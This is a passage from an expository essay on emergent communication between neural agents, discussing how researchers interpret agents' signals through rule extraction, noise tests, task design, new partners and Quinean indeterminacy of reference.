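*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) tentatively proposes a similar translator for more complex codes. Researchers would train a language model on the agents' messages and align it with human text. The paper rules out agents built on large language models, because they might use the word "I" only as a habit learned from human writing. A translator trained on human writing could introduce "I" in the same way, even if nothing in the agents' code corresponded to it.

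### Extracting rules from a list of attributes

Other researchers look for rules that link parts of a message to attributes of what the sender saw, instead of producing fluent English. In *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) describe a program that takes messages paired with sets of attributes and finds the string of symbols and the set of attributes that best predict each other. It then removes that pair from the data and repeats the search. In one code, it linked the symbol 32 to "circle" and the string 7, 7 to "not blue".

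Nobody knows the true dictionary of an emergent code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested the program on artificial codes they had designed and on human languages. One test used English captions, with a list of the objects in each photograph as the attributes. The program correctly linked "cat" to cats, but it linked "woman" to "person" because the list had no separate entry for women. Among its less confident results, it linked "sink" to toothbrushes. English speakers can see that the entries for "woman" and "sink" are wrong or incomplete, but no speaker could correct such entries for an emergent code.

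If two attributes always occur together, like the dogs and the bright patches, the program has no basis for choosing between them. It breaks some ties by choosing the smaller set of attributes, so it would choose either "dog" or "bright patch" over "dog and bright patch". This rule keeps the dictionary simple, but it isn't evidence about the agents.

In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) instead use a program that groups images that share an attribute and looks for positions in the messages where the symbol is always the same within the group. It then discards any position where the symbol never changes in the whole code, since that position can't distinguish between images.

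They applied it to ten senders trained on images of two shapes, such as a filled circle above a cross. The researchers listed the attributes by hand, including the two shapes, their relative position and some derived attributes, such as whether both shapes were filled. They trained three sets of senders that processed the images differently, and the program found six, eight or ten rules depending on the set. In one set, only three positions in the message varied. When all three held the symbol 10, the image contained a filled square and a filled circle, but the message didn't show which was which. The program could report this as "both filled" only because the researchers had listed that attribute.

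For the same senders, the program found no rule for the relative position of the shapes, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that the messages carry no information about it. They may be right, since the receivers chose the correct image only about 24 percent of the time. But the program looks for symbols that stay constant within a group, so it would find no rule if a sender used a symbol for "above" nine times out of ten, even though that symbol would give the receiver useful information.

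On a second set of images, cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects, the receivers were right about 95 percent of the time, but images with similar attributes did not get similar messages. The program found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender, and for one sender each rule tied a whole combination of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding. The researchers think the agents had a separate message for each concept, but the agents may instead have relied on features that were not on the list.

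Vanderplaetse and colleagues also report that the program sometimes fails to report an attribute's value when another attribute determines it, which they hope to fix. A better program could report both attributes, but if the two always apply to the same images, it will find the same rules for each and have no basis in the messages for preferring one.

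## Does success at the task fix what the signals are about?

When two attributes always occurred together in training, an experimenter can often separate them by making new images, such as a photograph of a dog at night. Researchers ran a similar test on agents whose signals seemed to name kinds of object, and the agents communicated almost as well when the images contained no objects.

### Agents that seemed to name kinds of object

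In an influential early experiment, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained the agents, a sender and a receiver, on pairs of photographs. Both agents saw the same two photographs, but only the sender knew which one was the target. It sent a single symbol, and the receiver, which saw the pair in random order, had to pick the target. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. The agents received the output of a network that could already recognise objects, rather than raw pixels, so information about kinds of object was easily available to them.

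The agents learned to pick the target 99 or 100 percent of the time. To find out what the symbols were about, the researchers noted which symbol the sender used most often for each kind of object and grouped the kinds by symbol. They then compared the groups with 20 broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, by measuring purity, the share of kinds that belong to the most common category in their group. The best sender had a purity of 46 percent, compared with about 19 percent expected if the symbols were shuffled. Another type of sender used only two symbols, which the researchers interpreted as a rough division into living and non-living things.

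The high success rate rules out the simplest version of that reading, in which A just means "a living thing". Suppose the sender looked only at the target, and sent A for living things and B for everything else. If both photographs showed living things, or neither did, the sender would send the same symbol whichever one was the target, and the receiver would have to guess. With two symbols, this happens in at least about half of all pairs, so the agents could be right at most about 75 percent of the time. They were right 99 percent of the time, so the sender must have been comparing the two photographs. A could still have meant "the more animal-like of the two".

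Lazaridou and colleagues designed a second version of the game to push the agents towards signalling kinds of object. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so the agents could not rely on details that only one of them had seen. The agents still succeeded, and purity rose a little, from 41 to 45 percent in one set-up. The researchers took their results to suggest that the symbols captured general properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones. But the purity expected by chance also rose, and in three of the four set-ups the margin over chance shrank.

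### Success on random noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both versions of the game with 100 symbols. They then gave the trained agents pairs of inputs made only of random numbers. If the symbols named kinds of object, the agents should have had to guess, and been right half the time.

| Agents trained on | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: random noise |
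|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Even the agents trained on different photographs did slightly better on noise than on the game they had learned.

This refutes the reading that a symbol means the target shows a particular kind of object, such as a dog. Treating the symbols sent for noise as mistakes, like a frog's snap at an airgun pellet, doesn't save that reading. The frog gets nothing from the pellet, but the agents still picked the right input and would have earned their reward if rewards had been given.

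A comparative reading, where a signal means something like "the one more like a dog", is harder to refute. A person can use that phrase to describe one of two clouds, and a friend may well pick the right one. Similarly, a network that had learned to measure how doglike a photograph is would also produce some number for random noise, and the agents could use those numbers to tell two noise inputs apart. So the noise test alone can't show that the agents learned nothing about dogs.

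Bouchacourt and Baroni ran a swap test to find out whether the agents were making comparisons. They showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, presenting each pair twice and switching which input was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 percent of the pairs. They took this to suggest that the sender was comparing the two inputs rather than naming a fixed property of the target.

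The swap test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sender that ignored the other input and used all 100 symbols equally often would also change its symbol for about 99 percent of pairs. A successful sender must change its symbol for some pairs anyway, since a receiver that gets the same symbol for both targets can only guess. The researchers say they saw the same patterns with as few as two symbols. If that includes the swap test, the two-symbol result is much better evidence, because a two-symbol sender that ignored the other input would change its symbol only about half the time. A more direct test would keep the target, replace the other input, and check whether the symbol changes.

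### How the agents sort the photographs

Bouchacourt and Baroni also looked at how the agents represented the photographs, using a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. Each agent first converts a photograph into a list of numbers. The two agents may arrange their numbers in different ways, so comparing the lists directly makes no sense. Instead, the researchers measured how similar each agent's lists were for every pair among 4,610 test photographs, and then calculated how well the two agents' similarities agreed. A score of 1 means that both agents rank the pairs in the same order, from most alike to least alike, and a score near 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

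When the agents saw the same photographs, they learned to communicate in 96 of 100 runs. In those runs, the sender and receiver had an average score of 0.98 with each other, which means they had come to sort the photographs in almost exactly the same way. But each agent's score with the input was only 0.33. The input came from the object-recognition network, which usually gave similar numbers to photographs of similar things. In the four runs that failed, the sender had stayed closer to the input, with a score of 0.58.

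Some similarities changed greatly between the input and the sender. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity of two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

The researchers found evidence against a harmless explanation, that the agents might simply have lost the ability to tell one dog from another. The agents never needed that ability, because the two photographs in a pair never showed the same kind of object. Losing it should have made photographs of dogs more alike in the sender's internal representations, but photographs of the same kind became less alike. In the input, two photographs of the same kind were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair, compared with 0.57 in the sender.

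This counts against the comparative reading, because a sender that measured how doglike things are should treat two dogs as alike. But the evidence is indirect, because the similarity scores use all of an agent's numbers, and the sender might rely on only a few of them when it chooses a symbol. The second version of the game gave similar but milder results, with a score of 0.90 between the agents and about 0.4 with the input. Only 19 of its 100 runs succeeded.

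Bouchacourt and Baroni go too far in concluding that the agents captured no conceptual properties. Agents trained on the same photographs still scored 72 percent when the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds. Details peculiar to one photograph can't explain that score, so the symbols must have correlated with something that photographs of one kind tend to share, such as a typical colour or background.

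The signals can therefore still be read in many ways in terms of colour, texture or brightness. Bouchacourt and Baroni call the properties the agents relied on "inscrutable", meaning only that nobody has worked out what they are. More tests could narrow the properties down, so this is not the inscrutability Quine had in mind, which no test could remove.

### Changing the game

Agents can solve a discrimination task by hashing, which means giving each item a short code that need not describe it. If the agents were relying on low-level details, researchers could change the game so that those details no longer helped. In *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, Mihai and Hare (2019) tried adding noise to the sender's image or rotating it, and also gave the agents a second task, guessing the rotation. *The emergence of visual semantics through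 communication games* (2021) found that adding noise to the sender's image did not make the messages correspond more closely to the kinds of object in the images, but that changing both agents' images independently helped considerably.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, did this on a larger scale. Their sender sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs. In some runs, the researchers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred each agent's copy of the photographs during training. They then tested the agents on familiar categories, on 80 new categories such as eucalyptus and drawer, and on noise. Guessing would be right 0.8 percent of the time.

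| Training | Familiar categories | New categories | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs, separate visual networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Unaltered photographs, one shared visual network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered photographs, separate visual networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered photographs, one shared visual network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The agents trained on altered photographs could no longer communicate about noise. They were also worse at the task, so someone judging the codes by task success would have preferred the ones that worked on noise.

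Dessì and colleagues point out that failing on noise doesn't show that the agents had learned to name kinds of object. They looked at random photographs for the nine symbols that one sender used most. One symbol seemed to go with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors and another with things that glow in the dark. No single English word fits these groups. A phrase such as "a bird on a branch" could still give a symbol's meaning, but a person who chose that phrase after seeing a handful of photographs could easily have chosen a different one.

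Making the wrong candidates resemble the target may not fix what the signals are about either. In *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, Keresztury and Bruni (2020) used images of scattered letters. The target kept the sender's arrangement, while each of the two wrong candidates changed the relative position of at least one pair of letters. A person would probably say which letter was where. The agents were right about 90 percent of the time, but the researchers could not train a classifier to tell from the messages which letters an image contained. A better classifier might have succeeded, so this is only moderate evidence that the agents described the images some other way.

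### Why a discrimination task allows arbitrary groupings

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that a discrimination task can reward a code that groups its inputs arbitrarily. They asked which codes get the best possible score when the wrong candidates are random and the receiver can learn any rule.

In a discrimination task, the best receiver rules out every candidate for which the sender would have sent a different message, and guesses among the rest. A wrong candidate therefore causes trouble only if it shares the target's message. With one wrong candidate, the chance of success is

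1 − ½ Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is the share of inputs that get the message m, and the sum runs over all the messages. Only these shares matter. The formula takes no account of which inputs have the same message, and the chance of success is highest when the sender uses all its messages equally often. The same holds with more candidates, although the formula is more complicated.

In a reconstruction task where the loss is the squared distance from the right input, the receiver does best by guessing the average of all the inputs that share the message. Its average loss is then the variance of the inputs within each message, averaged over the messages. The best sender keeps this loss small by giving the same message to inputs that are close together.

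Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, each equally likely, and the sender has two messages. It can split the numbers into two pairs in three ways:

| Inputs that share a message | Success at discrimination | Best reconstructions | Average variance within a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 3/4 | 0.5 and 10.5 | 0.25 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 3/4 | 5 and 6 | 25 |
| {0, 11} and {1, 10} | 3/4 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 25.25 |

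All three splits are optimal for discrimination. An uneven split that separates 0 from the other three numbers would succeed only 11 times in 16. For reconstruction, the first split is far better than the others. The third is useless, because the receiver would answer 5.5 whichever message it got.

Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are closer together, on average, than two inputs picked at random. This means the average variance within a message must be smaller than the variance of all the inputs, which here is 25.25. The first split easily meets this condition, the second barely does, and the third fails because its average is exactly 25.25.

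For reconstruction, every optimal code is provably semantically consistent, provided that the sender can use at least one consistent code. The same is not true of discrimination. A sender could assign messages to inputs at random, and if each message went to the same number of inputs and the receiver knew the assignment, no other code would do better.

The theorem shows which codes a discrimination task allows, but trained agents may not use them. A real receiver can't memorise a random assignment and apply it to photographs it has never seen. Ben Zion and colleagues also found an example of an inconsistent code that suits a receiver whose answers can't change too sharply, but this also shows only that such codes are possible.

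They therefore trained agents on both tasks, using images of a single coloured shape and messages of four symbols. To compare the codes, they used topographic similarity, a common measure of whether similar things get similar messages. It is the correlation, across all pairs of images, between how far apart the images are and how much their messages differ. They also measured the variance among images that got the same message, and compared it with the variance after shuffling the images among the messages.

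| | Trained on reconstruction | Trained on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right image out of 41 | 32% | 62% |
| Topographic similarity | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Variance within messages | 1,334 | 2,280 |
| Variance after shuffling | 2,555 | 2,794 |

The agents trained on discrimination were twice as good at it as those trained on reconstruction, but their messages were a much weaker indication of which images were alike. Their code was still not arbitrary, since its variance was 18 percent lower than after shuffling, compared with 48 percent lower for reconstruction. They also used fewer different messages than the reconstruction agents, although in theory a discrimination task rewards using as many as possible.

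On a second set of images, handwritten digits, topographic similarity was almost the same for both tasks, at 0.36 and 0.37, and the agents trained on reconstruction were also better at discrimination. The difference in variance appeared again, so the evidence for the theorem's practical importance is fairly good for variance but mixed for topographic similarity.

Researchers still use the plain discrimination task. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) deliberately uses it and describes the set-up as "about as 'vanilla' as is studied in the literature".

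### Who chose the distance?

Ben Zion and colleagues describe semantic consistency as a prerequisite for meaningful communication. But all three ways of splitting 0, 1, 10 and 11 into pairs have an obvious reading. The first, {0, 1} and {10, 11}, separates small numbers from large ones. The second, {0, 10} and {1, 11}, separates even numbers from odd ones. The third, {0, 11} and {1, 10}, separates the outer numbers from the inner ones, and only this split fails the consistency test. In their example of an inconsistent code, the sender uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on up to 6. We could read those messages as "one away from zero" and "two away from zero".

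These codes fail because the definition measures similarity by the distance between numbers. If we counted two numbers as close when they had the same last digit, the even and odd split would be the best of the three. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume distance reflects similarity of meaning. The distance between raw pixels is often a poor guide to that similarity in images, so they measured distances using a network they had trained to compress and redraw images. Their standard for comparing the two tasks therefore came from a reconstruction task, which may have favoured the agents trained on reconstruction.

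A reconstruction task favours some readings of the signals over others, but the designer decides which ones by choosing how to score inexact answers. If the score depends on how far the guess is from the correct number, the agents will learn to signal size, and if it depends on the last digit, they will learn to signal that digit. This choice matters in the same way as the choice of states did for informational content.

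Without a measure of closeness, even a reconstruction task no longer favours one grouping. In some versions, the receiver gives a probability for every possible input, and its score depends only on the probability it gave to the right one. Ben Zion and colleagues show that the best code is then the one whose messages carry the most information about the inputs. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) describes the conventional signalling game in the same terms. In the example with four numbers, each of the three splits carries one bit, so all three get the same score.

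Designers of discrimination tasks similarly influence what the signals are about by choosing which wrong candidates to include. If every wrong candidate has a different label from the target, the best codes use each message for only one label. If all the wrong candidates have the same label as the target, the label doesn't help identify the target, so the sender has a reason to give different messages to images that share a label. This may be why Levy and colleagues suspected that their agents were signalling camera angle or background when all the candidates came from one category.

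The number of targets can also matter. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that a game with a single target can never test whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". If the target is a blue circle among red squares, either meaning leads the receiver to it. With several targets, the receiver might have to accept every blue thing and reject everything else, so a message meaning "blue circle" would fail. But this overstates the limits of a single-target game. We could still show the sender a blue square and see whether it sends the same message, even though the reward would never have depended on the answer.

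Denamganaï also tested a reconstruction task in which the messages are in English. A natural language autoencoder has one network that describes a language model's internal activity and another that tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. He compared descriptions by how close the reconstruction came to the real activity. The original description produced a closer reconstruction than descriptions written for other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then changed a single claim in the original, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original did better than the altered version only 60 percent of the time, which could have been chance with just 35 conversations.

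Making one claim in a description false increased the angular error of the reconstruction by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with about 24 degrees for using a description of another conversation. Rewording a description without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78 degrees, more than making it false did. These results come from only one trained system and rest on the assumption that its original descriptions were true. Still, they fit what we would expect from a score based on distance, which gives the agents little reason to get a detail right if it hardly changes the reconstruction.

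### What new images can settle

We can test the sender in the dog example more fully by showing it two photographs, one of a cat with a bright patch and one of a dog at night. If it sends A only for the dog, the patch reading is wrong, and if it sends A only for the cat, the dog reading is wrong. Sending A for both would suggest that A means "a dog or a bright patch", and sending it for neither would suggest "a dog with a bright patch". We can then give the receiver A and see which of the same two photographs it picks. Its choice may not match the sender's use of A.

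After any such test, some readings will agree on every photograph we have tried and differ on some we haven't. But a sender with no memory and fixed weights has a definite response to every possible image, including those it is never shown. So the leftover readings are a case of underdetermination, and we could always rule out more of them by testing more images.

The sender's response to a new photograph may show what A means, or only what the sender does. Suppose we train two senders on the same photographs, and they differ only in their random starting weights. When later shown dogs at night, one sends A and the other doesn't. Both earned the same rewards in the same situations, so the task can't have made the difference. On Neander's view, A may mean different things for the two senders, because their networks have learned to respond to different features. If meaning depends on functional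 content, A means the same for both, and they differ only in how they go wrong on photographs unlike any in their training. Both views are consistent with the senders' different responses, so the new photograph doesn't settle which view is right.

The agents' success on noise leaves less room for this dispute than the dog at night does. We can call a response to an odd photograph a mistake when only one of two agents responds, but it is hard to say what the mistake would be when both agents' responses fit together and the receiver picks the right input 95 percent of the time. Someone who ties meaning strictly to past rewards could still object that noise played no part in the agents' training. But the kinds of object need not have played much of a part either, since the features that the agents used to tell noise inputs apart may also explain their success with the photographs.

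Changing the score can't separate coextensive readings any more than new images can. Two photographs are equally far apart whether we describe them as showing rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, so the reward is the same under both readings, whichever distance measure and wrong candidates we choose.

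## Do new partners show whether agents meant the same thing?

Two agents that take turns in the lamp game can earn the full reward with opposite codes. Testing them on new images can't reveal the mismatch, because every round between the two succeeds. Adding a third agent might, because it would have to interact with both. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that agents who coordinate successfully must understand each other. About half of their pairs coordinated perfectly while using the signals in opposite ways.

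### Two rooms and a switch

In Kondylidis and colleagues' game, the sender sits in one room and sees a red or green light. The receiver sits in another room and can open or close a switch. One act suits each colour, but nobody tells the agents which. Both earn 1 if the act suits the light and lose 1 if it doesn't. The sender never sees the switch and the receiver never sees the light, so they share only the signal and the reward. The researchers chose this setup as an extreme model of people and machines that perceive the world very differently.

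Call the agents A and B and the signals x and y, and suppose that red needs "close" and green needs "open". Agent A sends x for red and y for green, but it opens the switch when it receives x and closes it when it receives y. Agent B sends x for green and y for red, but it closes the switch on x and opens it on y. All four possible exchanges succeed:

| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
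| A | red | x | B | closes (right) |
| A | green | y | B | opens (right) |
| B | red | y | A | closes (right) |
| B | green | x | A | opens (right) |

A third agent, C, joins and receives x. If A sent it, the light is red and C must close the switch. If B sent it, the light is green and C must open the switch. The agents in this experiment learn how to respond to a signal regardless of who sent it, so any response C learns for x will be wrong for one of its partners. C has the same problem as a sender, because on a red light it would need to send y to A and x to B.

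To detect such cases, Kondylidis and colleagues measured how often the sender's intent was met. They counted it as met if the sender, on receiving its own signal, would have done what the receiver did. A successful misunderstanding is a round that earns the reward although the intent was not met. They ran each set-up 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds before a change in who could interact and 10,000 after it:

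| Set-up | Reward before | Intent met before | Change | Reward after | Intent met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | a third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all pairings allowed | 0.99 | 98% | a fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, one pairing barred | 0.99 | 50% | the barred pairing is allowed | 0.71 | 69% |

The 49 percent is an average of mostly extreme results. In about 40 percent of runs the sender's intent was nearly always met, and in another 40 percent it almost never was. The reward of 0.80 also averages two kinds of run. Pairs with matching codes returned to full reward after the third agent joined, while pairs with crossed codes did not.

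The crossed groups may have failed to recover partly because of how these agents learn. They stop exploring after 5,000 rounds, and by the time the third agent arrives they have built up large reward totals for their old habits. Other learners are more flexible. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) let separately trained communities of neural networks interact, and the smaller community soon adopted the larger one's code.

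### Why a third agent makes the difference

Two agents that take turns sending and receiving are in effect playing two games. In one, A's rule for sending has to fit B's rule for receiving, and in the other, B's rule for sending has to fit A's rule for receiving. A's own sending and receiving rules develop independently, because the agents keep separate reward totals for the two roles. Each game can settle on either of two signalling systems, so we would expect both games to settle on the same one about half the time, as they did. With three colours and three acts there are six signalling systems, and if all were equally likely, the games would match only one time in six.

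If three agents all interact and always succeed, each agent's sending rule must fit its own receiving rule. A and B both send to C, so if C always succeeds, A and B must use the same sending rule. B also sends to A, so A's receiving rule must fit B's sending rule, which is also A's. A therefore acts correctly on its own signals, and so do the others.

This chain breaks if B and C never interact. A's sending then has to fit the way B and C receive, and their sending has to fit the way A receives, but again nothing connects A's rule for sending to its rule for receiving. Adding agents doesn't help if the two rules remain unconnected. Kondylidis and colleagues also tried four agents in two groups of two, with each agent interacting only with the other group, and about half of the runs again ended in crossed codes.

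They conclude that a population needs at least three agents and that every agent must be able to interact with every other. The second condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose five agents, A to E, stand in a ring and interact only with their neighbours. A's sending fits B's receiving, which fits C's sending, which fits D's receiving, which fits E's sending, which fits A's receiving. A's rules for sending and receiving must therefore match. The same holds for any ring with an odd number of agents, but in a ring of four the chain returns to A's sending without reaching A's receiving.

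Several researchers have tested whether an agent can communicate with a copy of itself. Graesser and colleagues designed a game in which two networks each see half of an image, exchange messages, and must then both pick the right caption out of ten. Two agents trained only with each other did well together, but an agent from such a pair did no better than chance, at 10 percent, when paired with a copy of itself. Agents trained in communities of three or more did as well with copies of themselves as with others.

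Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, gave one agent a fruit and the other agent two tools, and rewarded them for choosing the better tool. The agents swapped roles freely and chose correctly about 97 percent of the time. When an agent played with a copy of itself, the figure fell to 67 percent. That was worse than agents trained without any messages, which chose correctly between 85 and 89 percent of the time by learning which tools are generally useful.

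Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, found the same weakness in pairs of agents that had to meet at the more valuable of two items on a grid. The pairs succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, but each agent failed when paired with a copy of itself. Training more than two agents together remedied this. So did including rounds in which an agent played with itself, as we would expect from the argument about chains.

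The argument assumes that agents can't tell their partners apart. If C could recognise A and B, it could learn to close the switch on A's x and open it on B's, much as a bilingual person handles a word that means different things in two languages. All the agents would then succeed without sharing a code.

It also assumes there are no spare signals. If a group has more signals than it needs, its members can understand several words for the same thing but prefer different ones, as when one person says "sofa" and another says "couch". Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, measured success separately from conventionality, the chance that two agents name the same thing in the same scene with the same symbol. They found that more conventional codes are easier to learn. But agents that prefer different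 symbols need not disagree about meaning.

### Is it a misunderstanding?

The measure of intent assumes that an agent sending a signal intends the response it would itself make to that signal. A opens the switch when it receives x, so when A sends x for a red light, the measure counts A as intending the switch to open. But A has earned rewards for sending x for red only when B closed the switch. If A's sending has any purpose, it is to get the switch closed, which B does.

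On the functional account, x has one content when A sends it and another when B does, so neither agent has misunderstood the other. Someone who thinks the signals have undivided content could agree, and say that x goes with red and closing when A sends it, and with green and opening when B does. A Dane and a Swede can talk similarly, each speaking their own language and understanding the other's.

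However, the Dane also understands Danish, whereas A doesn't understand its own signals. The measure of intent detects this lack of understanding. For people, what someone means by a word is so closely connected to how they would understand it from someone else that we use either as evidence of the other. These agents lack that connection, so it is unclear why A's habits as a receiver should take precedence over its habits as a sender.

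Kondylidis and colleagues have a better reason for the word "misunderstanding". The agents don't know which act suits which colour, and one might try to work this out by assuming that everyone uses the signals alike. A sends x for red and opens the switch when it receives x, so it would conclude that red needs "open", which is false. B would reach the same false conclusion from its own habits. An agent that reasoned like this would have misunderstood its partner. The agents in the experiment only add up rewards, so they have no such belief.

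Kondylidis and colleagues say that having three agents who all interact ensures that shared interpretations emerge. But someone who thinks there was no fact about what x meant for the pair could accept all their results and say that the third agent creates the shared meaning.

This view fits the groups that had three agents from the start, since C's presence shaped their codes as they formed. It fits the pairs less well, because two pairs with equally perfect records reacted differently when C arrived, so they must already have differed. An experimenter could have found the difference before then by giving A its own signal and watching the switch. Someone who denies that there was already a fact about meaning must therefore grant that there was already a fact about the agents' rules. They can still hold that this becomes a fact about a common meaning only once there is a wider group in which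 the signal can have a meaning.

### Communicating with strangers

Failure with a new partner does not always reveal a crossed code. Suppose we train two pairs separately, and the agents within each pair share a code, but one pair uses x for red and the other uses x for green. If we then pair an agent from one with an agent from the other, they will fail in every round, although neither misunderstood its original partner. C is a useful test because it starts without a code of its own.

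Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained each agent with itself as its partner and then paired it with agents it had never met. A teacher and a student first saw the same three items, one at a time, and the teacher sent a symbol for each. The teacher then saw one of the items alone and sent a symbol, and the student had to say which item it was. Without special training, strangers were right 39 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent they would get by guessing, because each agent had learned one fixed code and ignored the teaching.

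Cope and Schoots then disrupted the channel during training. In one version they replaced some of the teacher's symbols at random. With the best replacement rate, 30 percent, strangers later succeeded 98 percent of the time. In another version they reshuffled all the symbols at the start of every game, and strangers succeeded 96 percent of the time. The students had learned to pick up a new code during the game. With reshuffling, no symbol keeps its meaning for the student from one game to the next, so success with a stranger shows that the agents can establish a meaning together, not that their symbols meant the same thing before they met. The method also requires both agents to see the same items first, which they can't do in separate rooms.

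Agents can communicate with strangers without this preparation if their signals resemble what they are about. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained separate groups of agents to communicate by drawing lines. Kim notes that arbitrary symbols can be swapped without loss, so separate groups tend to develop codes that outsiders can't follow. When agents from different groups used drawings to pick out a handwritten digit from ten candidates, they succeeded 22.9 percent of the time if each group had a single agent and 89.8 percent if each had 256. With small colour photographs, success rose from 15.7 to 46 percent in groups of 64. The larger groups' drawings looked more like their targets, and agents whose drawings looked more like the targets did better with strangers. People would still find the drawings highly abstract, so it is hard to say which features of a digit they depict.

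In all the games so far, a reward or a correct answer guided the agents' training. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, argue that such feedback can't explain how communication begins, because if a listener can point to what it thinks the speaker meant, the two can already communicate about it without the new signal. This objection is weaker for the separate rooms, where the receiver never learns from the reward that the light was red.

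In their own model, nobody finds out whether an exchange succeeded. The two agents start with expectations about the likely topic, perhaps because both have just seen something surprising. The receiver combines its expectations with what it remembers of how others use the signal, picks an interpretation, and remembers it as if it were correct. For large, well-connected populations, Blythe and Fisch derive a condition for communication to emerge:

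e < c (1 − d) (g − (1 − d)/(1 + d))

Here c is how much the likely topics vary between conversations, g is how closely the two agents' expectations agree, and d is how much agents differ in their use of signals. The positive number e is larger if agents forget faster or expect signals to be more variable. If all agents behave identically, d is 0 and the last bracket is g − 1, which can't be positive, so communication never emerges. If d is 1/2, the bracket is positive whenever g is above 1/3. Differences between agents help communication emerge because agents who rarely use the most popular signal for a topic move towards it faster than the agents who use it most move away from it.

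Agents in this model can't end up with crossed codes like those of A and B, because each agent uses one set of memories both to choose signals and to interpret them. The model also gives every agent the same list of possible meanings from the start. It can explain how a population comes to attach a signal to one item on the list, but not what makes that item "rabbit" rather than "undetached part of a rabbit".

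### What every partner would have in common

Adding new partners doesn't settle which of these two readings is right either. The argument about three agents depends only on which signal goes with which situation, and that is the same on coextensive readings. If A and B use x for photographs of rabbits, and C learns the code from both of them, C receives x with the same photographs and earns its reward for the same choices whether we take x to mean "a rabbit" or "an undetached part of a rabbit". The same would be true of any further partners.

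Two agents can interpret a signal differently and still both succeed with a new partner. If agent A responds to dogs and agent B responds to the bright patches that always appeared with dogs in training, a new agent C can learn from the same photographs and succeed with both.

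## Does structure in a code remove indeterminacy or create it?

"A rabbit" and "an undetached part of a rabbit" remain equally good readings of a signal even with new images, new ways of scoring or new partners. Combining the signal with others might favor one reading. English speakers combine "rabbit" with other words in "white rabbit", "two rabbits" and "the rabbit's ear", and a reading that suits "rabbit" alone may not suit these phrases.

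Philosophers disagree about whether structure in a code creates indeterminacy or reduces it. Quine thought that a signal with no parts raises no question of reference, and that the problem begins when an observer divides messages into words. Bergman finds indeterminacy in simple representations, and expects it to decrease as they become more connected with each other.

Both could be right, because they ask different questions. Bergman's frog example is about which condition a whole signal represents, a fly or a small dark thing. Quine asks what the parts of a message refer to once we know when the whole is true. Structure could help answer Bergman's question while creating Quine's. But they conflict over "gavagai", because if longer messages can rule out the rabbit-part reading, Quine's best-known example fails.

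### White feet and white rabbits

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that longer messages count against the rabbit-part reading. Two-word messages are enough to illustrate his argument.

Suppose "ga" goes with rabbits and "wi" goes with white things, and an observer wonders whether "ga" is true of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. The agents see a black rabbit with one white foot, and they don't send "wi ga". We would expect this if "ga" is true of rabbits, because the rabbit isn't white. But if "ga" is true of undetached rabbit parts, then "wi ga" is true of the white foot, and the agents should be willing to send it.

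A defender of the part reading can change the meaning of "wi" to "part of a white animal". The white foot belongs to a black animal, so "wi ga" is now false, as it should be. But the agents also combine "wi" with other words. Suppose they send "hu" for hutches and "ea" for ears. On the part reading, these words are true of hutch parts and ear parts. The agents send "wi hu" for a white hutch, although no part of a hutch is part of an animal. They also send "wi ea" for a white ear on a black rabbit.

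The defender could try "part of a white thing" instead. This works for the hutch and the ear, but the black rabbit's white foot is a white thing too, and its toes are parts of it. The toes are also rabbit parts, so "wi ga" is true again.

| Scene and message | Do the agents send it? | "wi" means "white" | "wi" means "part of a white animal" | "wi" means "part of a white thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
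| White rabbit, "wi ga" | yes | true | true | true |
| Black rabbit with a white foot, "wi ga" | no | true (wrong) | false | true (wrong) |
| White hutch, "wi hu" | yes | true | false (wrong) | true |
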